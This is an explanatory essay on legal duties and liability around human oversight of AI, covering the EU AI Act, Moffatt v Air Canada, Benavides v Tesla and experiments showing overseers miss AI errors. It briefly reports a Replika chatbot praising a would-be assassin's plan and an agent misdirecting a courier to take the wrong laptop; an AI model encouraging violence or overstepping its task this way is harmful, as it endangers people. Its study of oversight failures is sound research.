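
The test under Article 22 is whether a human took part in a particular decision. The EU's AI Act instead requires the people who build and use a high-risk system to make human oversight possible. Its high-risk list includes systems that help public authorities grant or withdraw essential benefits, so it would cover the agency's software.

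Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider, which must design the system, including its user interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

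| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | The caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | She knew it made mistakes but not that late wages caused some of them |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Her trainer's general warning may have helped a little |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She saw a recommendation and a score, but not the reason for them |
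| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She could reject a recommendation with one click, though the quota discouraged it |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | She could block single cases, but only the director could switch the system off |

The firm's best defence under (a) is its manual, which described the problem with late wages, though a regulator could answer that the information had to reach the overseer. The firm looks weakest on (c). It seems to have done its part on (d), because the quota was the agency's idea.

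Article 26 requires the agency, as deployer, to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. If the manual required users to check late-wage cases by hand and the director ignored it, the agency broke the first duty. It probably broke the second by leaving the caseworker untrained on the system's main weakness.

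Article 26 is harder to apply to the three minutes because it does not mention time. Gaube and colleagues list available time and resources among the organisational factors that effective oversight depends on, and a regulator could reasonably treat time as part of the "necessary support". Otherwise, an agency could appoint an excellent overseer and train her thoroughly, yet leave her too little time to do the job. Neither article imposes a duty on the overseer, so the caseworker would not breach the AI Act by failing to open the file.

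The EU AI Act does not generally require a human in the loop, and a human on the loop may be enough. According to Baum and colleagues, even setting an agent's limits in advance is arguably in line with Article 14. The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

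None of these duties binds the agency yet. The EU's Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. It requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 14, and these could settle whether "effectively" implies enough time. Until the rules apply, a family in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

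### Firing workers and using force

In September 2026 CBS News reported that California's governor had approved a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone (*Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*). The duty falls on employers, so one whose software dismissed a worker without any human decision would plainly be in breach, much as Uber was under the Dutch regulator's reading of Article 22. A manager who spends three minutes confirming a dismissal raises the same difficulty as the caseworker's click, and the ban will protect workers only if courts look at what the manager did. It might matter to a California worker in the caseworker's position if software counted her files and recommended dismissing her for completing fewer than 160.

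Military rules are more flexible. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and those who use the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive is an internal policy that binds the department and its staff, so if a programme skipped a required review, a victim's relatives could not easily do anything about it.

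Under the directive, a commander may exercise judgment in advance, by choosing the weapon, the area and the type of target. The directive does not require a person to approve each target or define "appropriate" by a number of minutes. The ICO takes almost the opposite position on ordinary decisions, since it does not count designing a system as involvement in what the system later decides about a person. An officer with three minutes to confirm a target might satisfy the directive because of decisions others made weeks earlier, but under the ICO's criteria, his review in those three minutes would have to be sufficient on its own.

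International talks have not settled the details. In 2019 the expert group that meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The group's current mandate is to formulate elements of a possible instrument, which may or may not be a treaty, and to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Governments therefore have a reason to prefer phrases such as "human judgment and control", which each can interpret in its own way.

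### Do these rules make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. He argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies require of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise the systems, because officials can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a human has the last word, which shifts blame from the agency and its supplier to the frontline worker.

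If Green is right, the caseworker does more harm than good as a safeguard, because her presence let the director buy the system, set the quota and call the result a human decision. Otherwise he would have had to defend a machine that cut off families by itself, and he might have been unable to.

One reply, based on the ICO's approach, is that an agency gains nothing by appointing someone to rubber-stamp decisions if the law treats a rubber stamp as no human involvement. But a regulator has to find out what the reviewer actually does, and most employers in the ICO's recruitment work believed their human involvement was meaningful. The reply also works better in the EU, where a decision without meaningful human involvement can be unlawful, than in the UK, where the agency can usually carry on and add the safeguards.

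Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's diagnosis. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose designing oversight better and judging it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also distinguish between more and less ambitious goals for oversight. An overseer may only have to take over when the system fails, may have to detect its errors, or may have to work with it to do better than either would alone. A law that requires only "effective" oversight does not specify which goal oversight must meet, so an agency could meet the least ambitious one and claim to have achieved the most ambitious.

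Green's first objection does not address human review that takes place after someone contests a decision. A caseworker who looks only at the system's output may be bad at spotting its errors, but the parents could have shown where the money came from. When someone contests a decision, the reviewer receives new information and a specific point to check, which is much easier than finding one wrong recommendation among 160. This supports a right to be heard more than it supports requiring a human to click "approve" before every decision, but such a right helps only people who know enough to object.

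Green wants to shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. Article 27 of the AI Act goes part of the way by requiring public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, but it does not have to show that the oversight works. The director could truthfully have written that a trained caseworker approves every recommendation. Under Green's proposal, he would have had to give caseworkers a day's worth of files with known errors in them, allow three minutes for each file, and publish how many errors they caught.

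## Laws on who is liable after harm

Green's test would take place before an agency starts using a system. Once someone has suffered harm, other laws determine who must pay and whether anyone has committed a crime. Some of these laws make people pay even if they did nothing wrong.

### What a claimant or prosecutor must prove

The table gives the usual rules in common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, though details vary. A civil claimant has to show that her case is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

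| Basis | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Why AI makes proof hard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind | A new system may have no settled standard of care, and it may be impossible to show what it would have done if the defendant had been more careful |
| Strict liability | The defendant's activity caused the harm, and it is an activity to which the law attaches liability without fault | The law may not cover the use of AI, and the claimant must still trace the harm to the system |
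| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Software may not count as a product, and the maker has most of the evidence |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a civil wrong in the course of the job, so the employer must pay | Software is not an employee and cannot commit a civil wrong |
| Criminal liability | The defendant did something the law forbids, usually with a particular state of mind, such as intention or recklessness | The person who gave the system its goal may not have intended or foreseen what it did |

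Negligence law requires less foresight than Matthias thinks is needed for responsibility. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy was playing there when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords found in the boy's favour because burns are a foreseeable kind of harm from a paraffin lamp. By the same reasoning, the maker of a learning machine could be negligent without being able to predict the particular accident.

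The family in the benefit case would still struggle to win damages. If the caseworker was negligent, the agency is vicariously liable for her mistake. But if no competent person could have caught the error in three minutes, she was not negligent, and the family would have to show that the director was negligent in setting the quota. An employer who makes an overseer's job impossible therefore weakens one of the claims against itself. The family would also have to prove that the caseworker would have rejected the recommendation with more time, which is doubtful because of automation bias. Courts in common-law countries also often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence. The parents would probably do better to appeal against the decision and claim the missing payments.

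### Payment without blame

Even negligence does not always involve moral fault. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. She had done her best, but the English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver. Lord Denning, one of the judges, said although she was not morally at fault, she was legally liable because she was insured and should bear the risk.

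Lawyers defend strict liability for products on similar grounds. A manufacturer profits from the product, can insure against accidents and spread the cost through its prices, and can do more than its customers to make the product safer. None of this implies that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

An insurer can settle a claim without anyone giving the victim the explanation that Kiener thinks they are owed. The payment also does not close Danaher's retribution gap.

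### Companies that blame their software

The dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt was arranging travel after his grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page that contradicted this, and the airline later refused him the discount.

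Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. In February 2024 he held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He found that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply.

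The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case was also easy, because Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answers with its own policy. A company has a better defence against a negligence claim if its system does something that no reasonable test would have revealed.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability, because the law does not create a new one. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

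These remaining defences matter because Matthias's argument is about foresight as well as autonomy. A company in California cannot defend itself by arguing that the system acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have known what the system would do. Courts will have to decide when the second argument only rewords the first.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company that supplied the screening software instead of the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none of them. He claimed that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied, much as SCHUFA did, that its customers make the decisions.

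In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California allowed part of the case against Workday to go ahead. US employment discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and she held that Workday could plausibly be one because employers had allegedly delegated to it the work of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. The agent would be the company, not its software. She distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet, which only sorts applicants according to the employer's instructions.

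Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact. For these, a claimant has to show that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Statistics about the results may be enough to show this, even if no one can explain how the software scores applicants. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did.

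If the same reasoning applied to benefits decisions, the firm that built the agency's system could not avoid responsibility just because a caseworker clicked the button. But Lin was interpreting discrimination statutes, and a court might not extend her reading to other kinds of harm.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and defines software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the definition includes cloud services and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

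An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than the law requires. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning.

The directive makes these things easier to prove. For example, suppose an insulin pump uses software that learns a patient's habits. After an update, it gives her far too much insulin, and she spends a week in hospital. Her claim could proceed as follows:

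1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records and the pump's log. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, and to present it in an understandable form. The order must be proportionate and take account of trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also does so if she shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
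3. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the overdose if an overdose is typical of such a defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the overdose, is likely. The court must then presume whichever she has shown to be likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. If the EU AI Act's oversight rules count as safety rules of the kind described in step 2, a system that gives its overseer no way to interpret its output could be presumed defective when someone is injured.

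Matthias thought that learning machines would leave a gap in liability as well as in blame. For physical injuries, the directive closes most of that gap. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

The development risk defence may leave a gap in liability. Under it, a manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering. If a learning system injured someone through such a defect, its maker might therefore have to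 pay in Finland but not in Germany, though the maker's moral responsibility would presumably be the same in both countries.

The directive would not help the benefits family. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It covers financial losses only when they result from such harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable, even without fault, if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. The mother could claim only if losing the benefit had made her ill, and she would still need to show that the software was defective as the directive defines it. Her claim would be against the manufacturer, because the directive generally does not cover organisations that only use a product.

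### Which states have adopted it

The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products. Member states have until the same date to put the directive into national law.

Reed Smith found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the new EU Product Liability Directive into national law. Twelve more states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026), bringing the total to at least four. On 4 December, Ireland had not published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on the same day that Austria's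 government had consulted on a draft but had not put a bill before parliament.

If a state misses the deadline for writing a directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The state's courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state.

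Even states that adopt the directive on time will have somewhat different rules. German courts will be able to order third parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence, but will not presume a defect if they refuse. Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold for the presumptions than "excessive" difficulty. This may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient.

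### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. National law would still have determined what counted as fault and what losses people could recover, so in some countries the directive could have covered financial loss or discrimination. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. For a high-risk system, failing to follow the provider's instructions would have been one such breach.

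The presumption might not have helped a family whose benefits agency ignored the manual. According to the proposal's recitals, there was no need to cover harm from a human decision if the AI system had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that tracing such harm to a human act is no harder than usual. The caseworker's click could therefore have deprived the family of the presumption.

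In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Member states were divided, and industry groups argued that companies did not need more rules on top of the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive. The Commission was also trying to reduce regulation to make European companies more competitive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that members of the European Parliament were split over reviving such rules. Without such rules, people who suffer only financial loss have to rely on national law, which may require them to prove both fault and causation without a presumption in their favour.

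### How the *Benavides* jury divided responsibility

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on, but McGee had dropped his phone and was looking for it. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died at 22, and he was severely injured.

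McGee was in effect the system's overseer, since he was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Tesla argued that he was the sole cause of the crash and that it had warned drivers extensively. The plaintiffs answered that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla's claims about it had misled McGee. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Benavides and Angulo were only standing beside a parked car, whereas a driver who sues Tesla may have been careless himself.

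In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded Benavides's parents $59 million before applying this split, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's 33% share of Angulo's compensation was $23.1 million, according to the news report *Benavides v. Tesla*, so the full amount must have been $70 million.

| Compensation | Full amount | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
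|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides | $59.00 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
| Angulo | $70.00 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Total | $129.00 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing its total to $242.57 million. McGee did not owe the $86.43 million because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

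Tesla owes nearly five times as much in punitive damages as in compensation, although the jury assigned it only a third of the responsibility. Shares of responsibility determine how compensation is divided, while punitive damages in Florida require intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a threshold that courts have compared to criminal recklessness, according to the law firm WSHB. A jury can therefore find that the driver was the main cause of a crash and still award large punitive damages against the manufacturer.

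In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* reported on 9 November 2026 that Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness.

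In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that even if it remains liable, Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, which would reduce its total to about $170 million. It also argued that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the same amount as that compensation, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. If the court also agreed to cut the full compensation to $69 million, Tesla would pay about $45.5 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial.

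Under the EU directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party's act and a defect together cause an injury. A manufacturer in Tesla's position would therefore owe the full $129 million in compensation, if the harm were valued the same, and might then recover part of it from the driver under national law. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for pain and suffering. But an innocent bystander would not lose two thirds of her compensation because the driver could not pay. This rule is closer to Kiener's view of shared responsibility, although he writes about explanations rather than money.

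### Crimes that nobody intended

Criminal law has more trouble with autonomous systems, because most serious offences require a guilty state of mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that hire people for physical jobs, which they can already do through a website called RentAHuman. One AI agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at a door in Barcelona.

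Suppose a user tells an AI agent to recover a laptop he has lost. The agent picks out the wrong laptop and pays a courier to collect it from an office. The courier honestly believes the laptop belongs to the user, and the user does not know the agent has made a mistake. Neither is dishonest, so neither commits theft. If a human had knowingly sent the courier to take someone else's laptop, the law would treat that person as the thief and the courier as an "innocent agent". But software cannot be guilty of a crime, so here the law has nobody to treat as the thief.

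Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who was caught on royal grounds with a crossbow after planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a Replika chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." English courts have treated very slight encouragement as enough to make someone an accessory to murder, so Krook thinks a person who gave the same answers would probably have been guilty too. Chail himself intended the crime and was convicted, so there was still someone to punish. The laptop case is harder because nobody had a guilty mind.

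Causing harm can be a crime even if no one intended it. A person is reckless if she knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, and in many countries causing a death through gross negligence is a form of manslaughter. If the user knew that his agent often ordered couriers to take other people's property, his instruction would seem much more blameworthy, though recklessness would not be enough to convict him of theft. Prosecutors may find it easier to prove a case against the person most directly involved than against a company, as with the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash.

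To close the gap, Krook proposes strict criminal liability for users and for the people AI agents hire, where the risks are common knowledge. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, and would hold developers strictly liable for some harm to the public. The offence of bypassing safeguards is the easiest to justify, because the offender acts knowingly. Strict criminal liability for a courier hired by an agent is much harder to defend. A company can treat a civil award as a cost of business and insure against it, but a conviction condemns the person. A courier who had no reason to suspect the agent would be condemned only because the law could not convict the software.

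### Should an AI system be a legal person?

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, so an AI system would not have to be conscious to become one. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but the EU has not created one. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

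Leibo and colleagues defend a limited version of legal personhood, under which an AI agent could face sanctions without having the right to vote. They cite ships and New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 because this suited both Māori and state law. An AI agent would need a stable identity, perhaps through registration, so that a court could find it and the money it controls.

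The main objection to making AI agents legal persons is that companies could use them to avoid paying damages. Suppose a firm registers a trading agent as a legal person, gives it $10,000 and keeps the profits. If the agent causes losses of $5 million, the victims can recover at most $10,000 from it. Company law already has this problem, though courts sometimes hold a company's owners liable for its debts. Air Canada's argument in *Moffatt* would have been stronger if the chatbot had been a legal person, and Moffatt might have won a judgment against a chatbot with no money to pay it.

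Making an AI agent a legal person adds little for victims when a firm or an owner can be found. A legislature could require every registered agent to carry enough insurance, but it could impose the same duty on the firm that uses the agent. The case for personhood is stronger when an agent controls money and has no identifiable owner, because victims otherwise have nobody to sue. Even then, a court might be able to seize the money under a narrower law, like the one that lets it arrest a ship, without giving the agent any rights.

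## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

If a family sued over a caseworker's mistake about their benefits, a court might ask whether a competent person could have caught it. Laws that require human oversight assume that overseers can usually catch mistakes. Researchers test this assumption by giving people recommendations from an AI system, some of them wrong, and measuring how often people reject the wrong ones. In most of these experiments, people miss many errors, though the number depends on what they know, what they can check and how often the system is wrong.

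### Doctors who received faulty advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers picked half of the doctors at random and put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

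If the scores average all six cases and the errors did harm only in the three faulty ones, the doctors' scores on those three fell by about 28 points. Automation bias may not explain the whole drop, because the other doctors had correct recommendations for the same patients, and the doctors with faulty advice lacked that help. A third group without AI would have shown whether bad advice is worse than none. An experiment with 223 health professionals suggests that it is. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below its baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education.

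Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect in an earlier study of mammograms, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists each sorted 50 mammograms into the standard reporting categories. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

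| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. In the 2025 trial, doctors were also vulnerable, even though they had training and were free to ignore the AI. The two effects are hard to compare in size because the doctors in Pakistan were marked on their reasoning as well as their final diagnosis.

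### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

People may do badly at catching errors because they have too little time to check. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave some participants plenty of time. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In both studies, participants judged answers from a language model that was right on three questions out of four.

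In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed each answer, questioned a chatbot and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the answers the model gave when the researchers asked it directly.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of these 72 cases, the chatbot had given the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant was lucky, already knew the answer or had made a slip. In the remaining 40, about one in five of all the errors, participants succeeded through their own scrutiny, either by catching the chatbot contradicting itself or by questioning it in different ways to work out the answer.

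In the second study, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The main comparison group scored 74%, still no better than accepting every answer. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for one claim in an answer may have made people more confident in the whole answer.

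Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study. This is only weak evidence that seeing the AI's answer first can make people do worse, because the group was tiny and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

These studies do not rule out that more time would have helped the caseworker. The participants had to learn some surgery or contract law before they could spot an error, but she only had to read a letter already in the file.

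The results fit a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, though the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The combination tended to do worse than the better one in decision tasks and to surpass it in creating content. It also did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI on their own, probably because people who know more than the system can tell which recommendations to reject.

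In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a simple strategy could explain part of this advantage. People answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy stops working once the model knows everything its overseer knows, so the advantage may shrink as AI improves.

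Overseers can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, those given a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

### Professionals who chose between applicants

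The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers stop discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

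A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic system, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair system did not show this preference, and those who used the generic system discriminated against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias over nationality.

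Yet the professionals didn't follow either system very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own account of the project, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The systems' weak influence was still enough to reverse the direction of discrimination.

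How often overseers reject recommendations does not by itself show how good their oversight is. An overseer who rejects recommendations at random looks independent but catches errors only by luck. Good oversight means rejecting bad recommendations more often than good ones, and these professionals did not do that. They may not have been trying to, since the experiment paid them for picking high performers and not for being fair. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

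Comparisons like this are still scarce in hiring, as Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out, but researchers have studied court decisions for longer. In 2019 Green and Chen asked people recruited online to predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial. Seeing a risk score improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the score alone, and the score affected their judgments of Black and white defendants differently. The Commission's experiment found that professionals can also fail to correct a system's bias.

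In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court gave the judge a risk score in some real cases and withheld it in others. Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. A later analysis of the trial found that the score didn't make those decisions significantly more accurate, but that the judge did better than the score alone would have. In Green and Chen's experiment, the score had done better than the online volunteers. Experienced judges know things that such volunteers don't, so that result doesn't show that human review always makes decisions worse.

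### Why people miss errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes automation bias partly to mental shortcuts and partly to users' belief that the system's judgment is better than their own. People then overlook problems that the system fails to flag, or act on its bad advice. Deferring to the system is sometimes reasonable, because someone whose only information is that it is right 95% of the time makes the fewest mistakes by accepting every recommendation.

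Overseers therefore need information of their own. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a human check adds safety when human and machine make different mistakes, and that the most dangerous situation is when people defer to wrong outputs. Suppose the agency's software is wrong in 5% of cases, and a caseworker who decides each case separately is also wrong in 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases, or two of the 800 cases in a five-day week. The agency could catch all the other errors by looking into every disagreement. If the caseworker just copies the software, all 40 of its errors that week get through.

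Unless she opened the file, the real caseworker had no information that could have led her to disagree.

Rare errors are harder to catch because people stop looking for them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises long-standing research on vigilance, which finds that people monitoring for a signal are more likely to miss it as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar pattern among people overseeing AI agents. Some of the agents' work contained silent defects, which gave no obvious sign of a problem. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small, and the paper presents this evidence as suggestive.

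Participants in that study were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's outcome did not correct their confidence. An overseer may therefore not notice that her checks have stopped working.

Time pressure makes automation bias more dangerous, especially if the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026). People also defer more when an answer is hard to verify. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on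 borderline cases. The workshops were about how to design the work, and did not measure which approach caught more errors.

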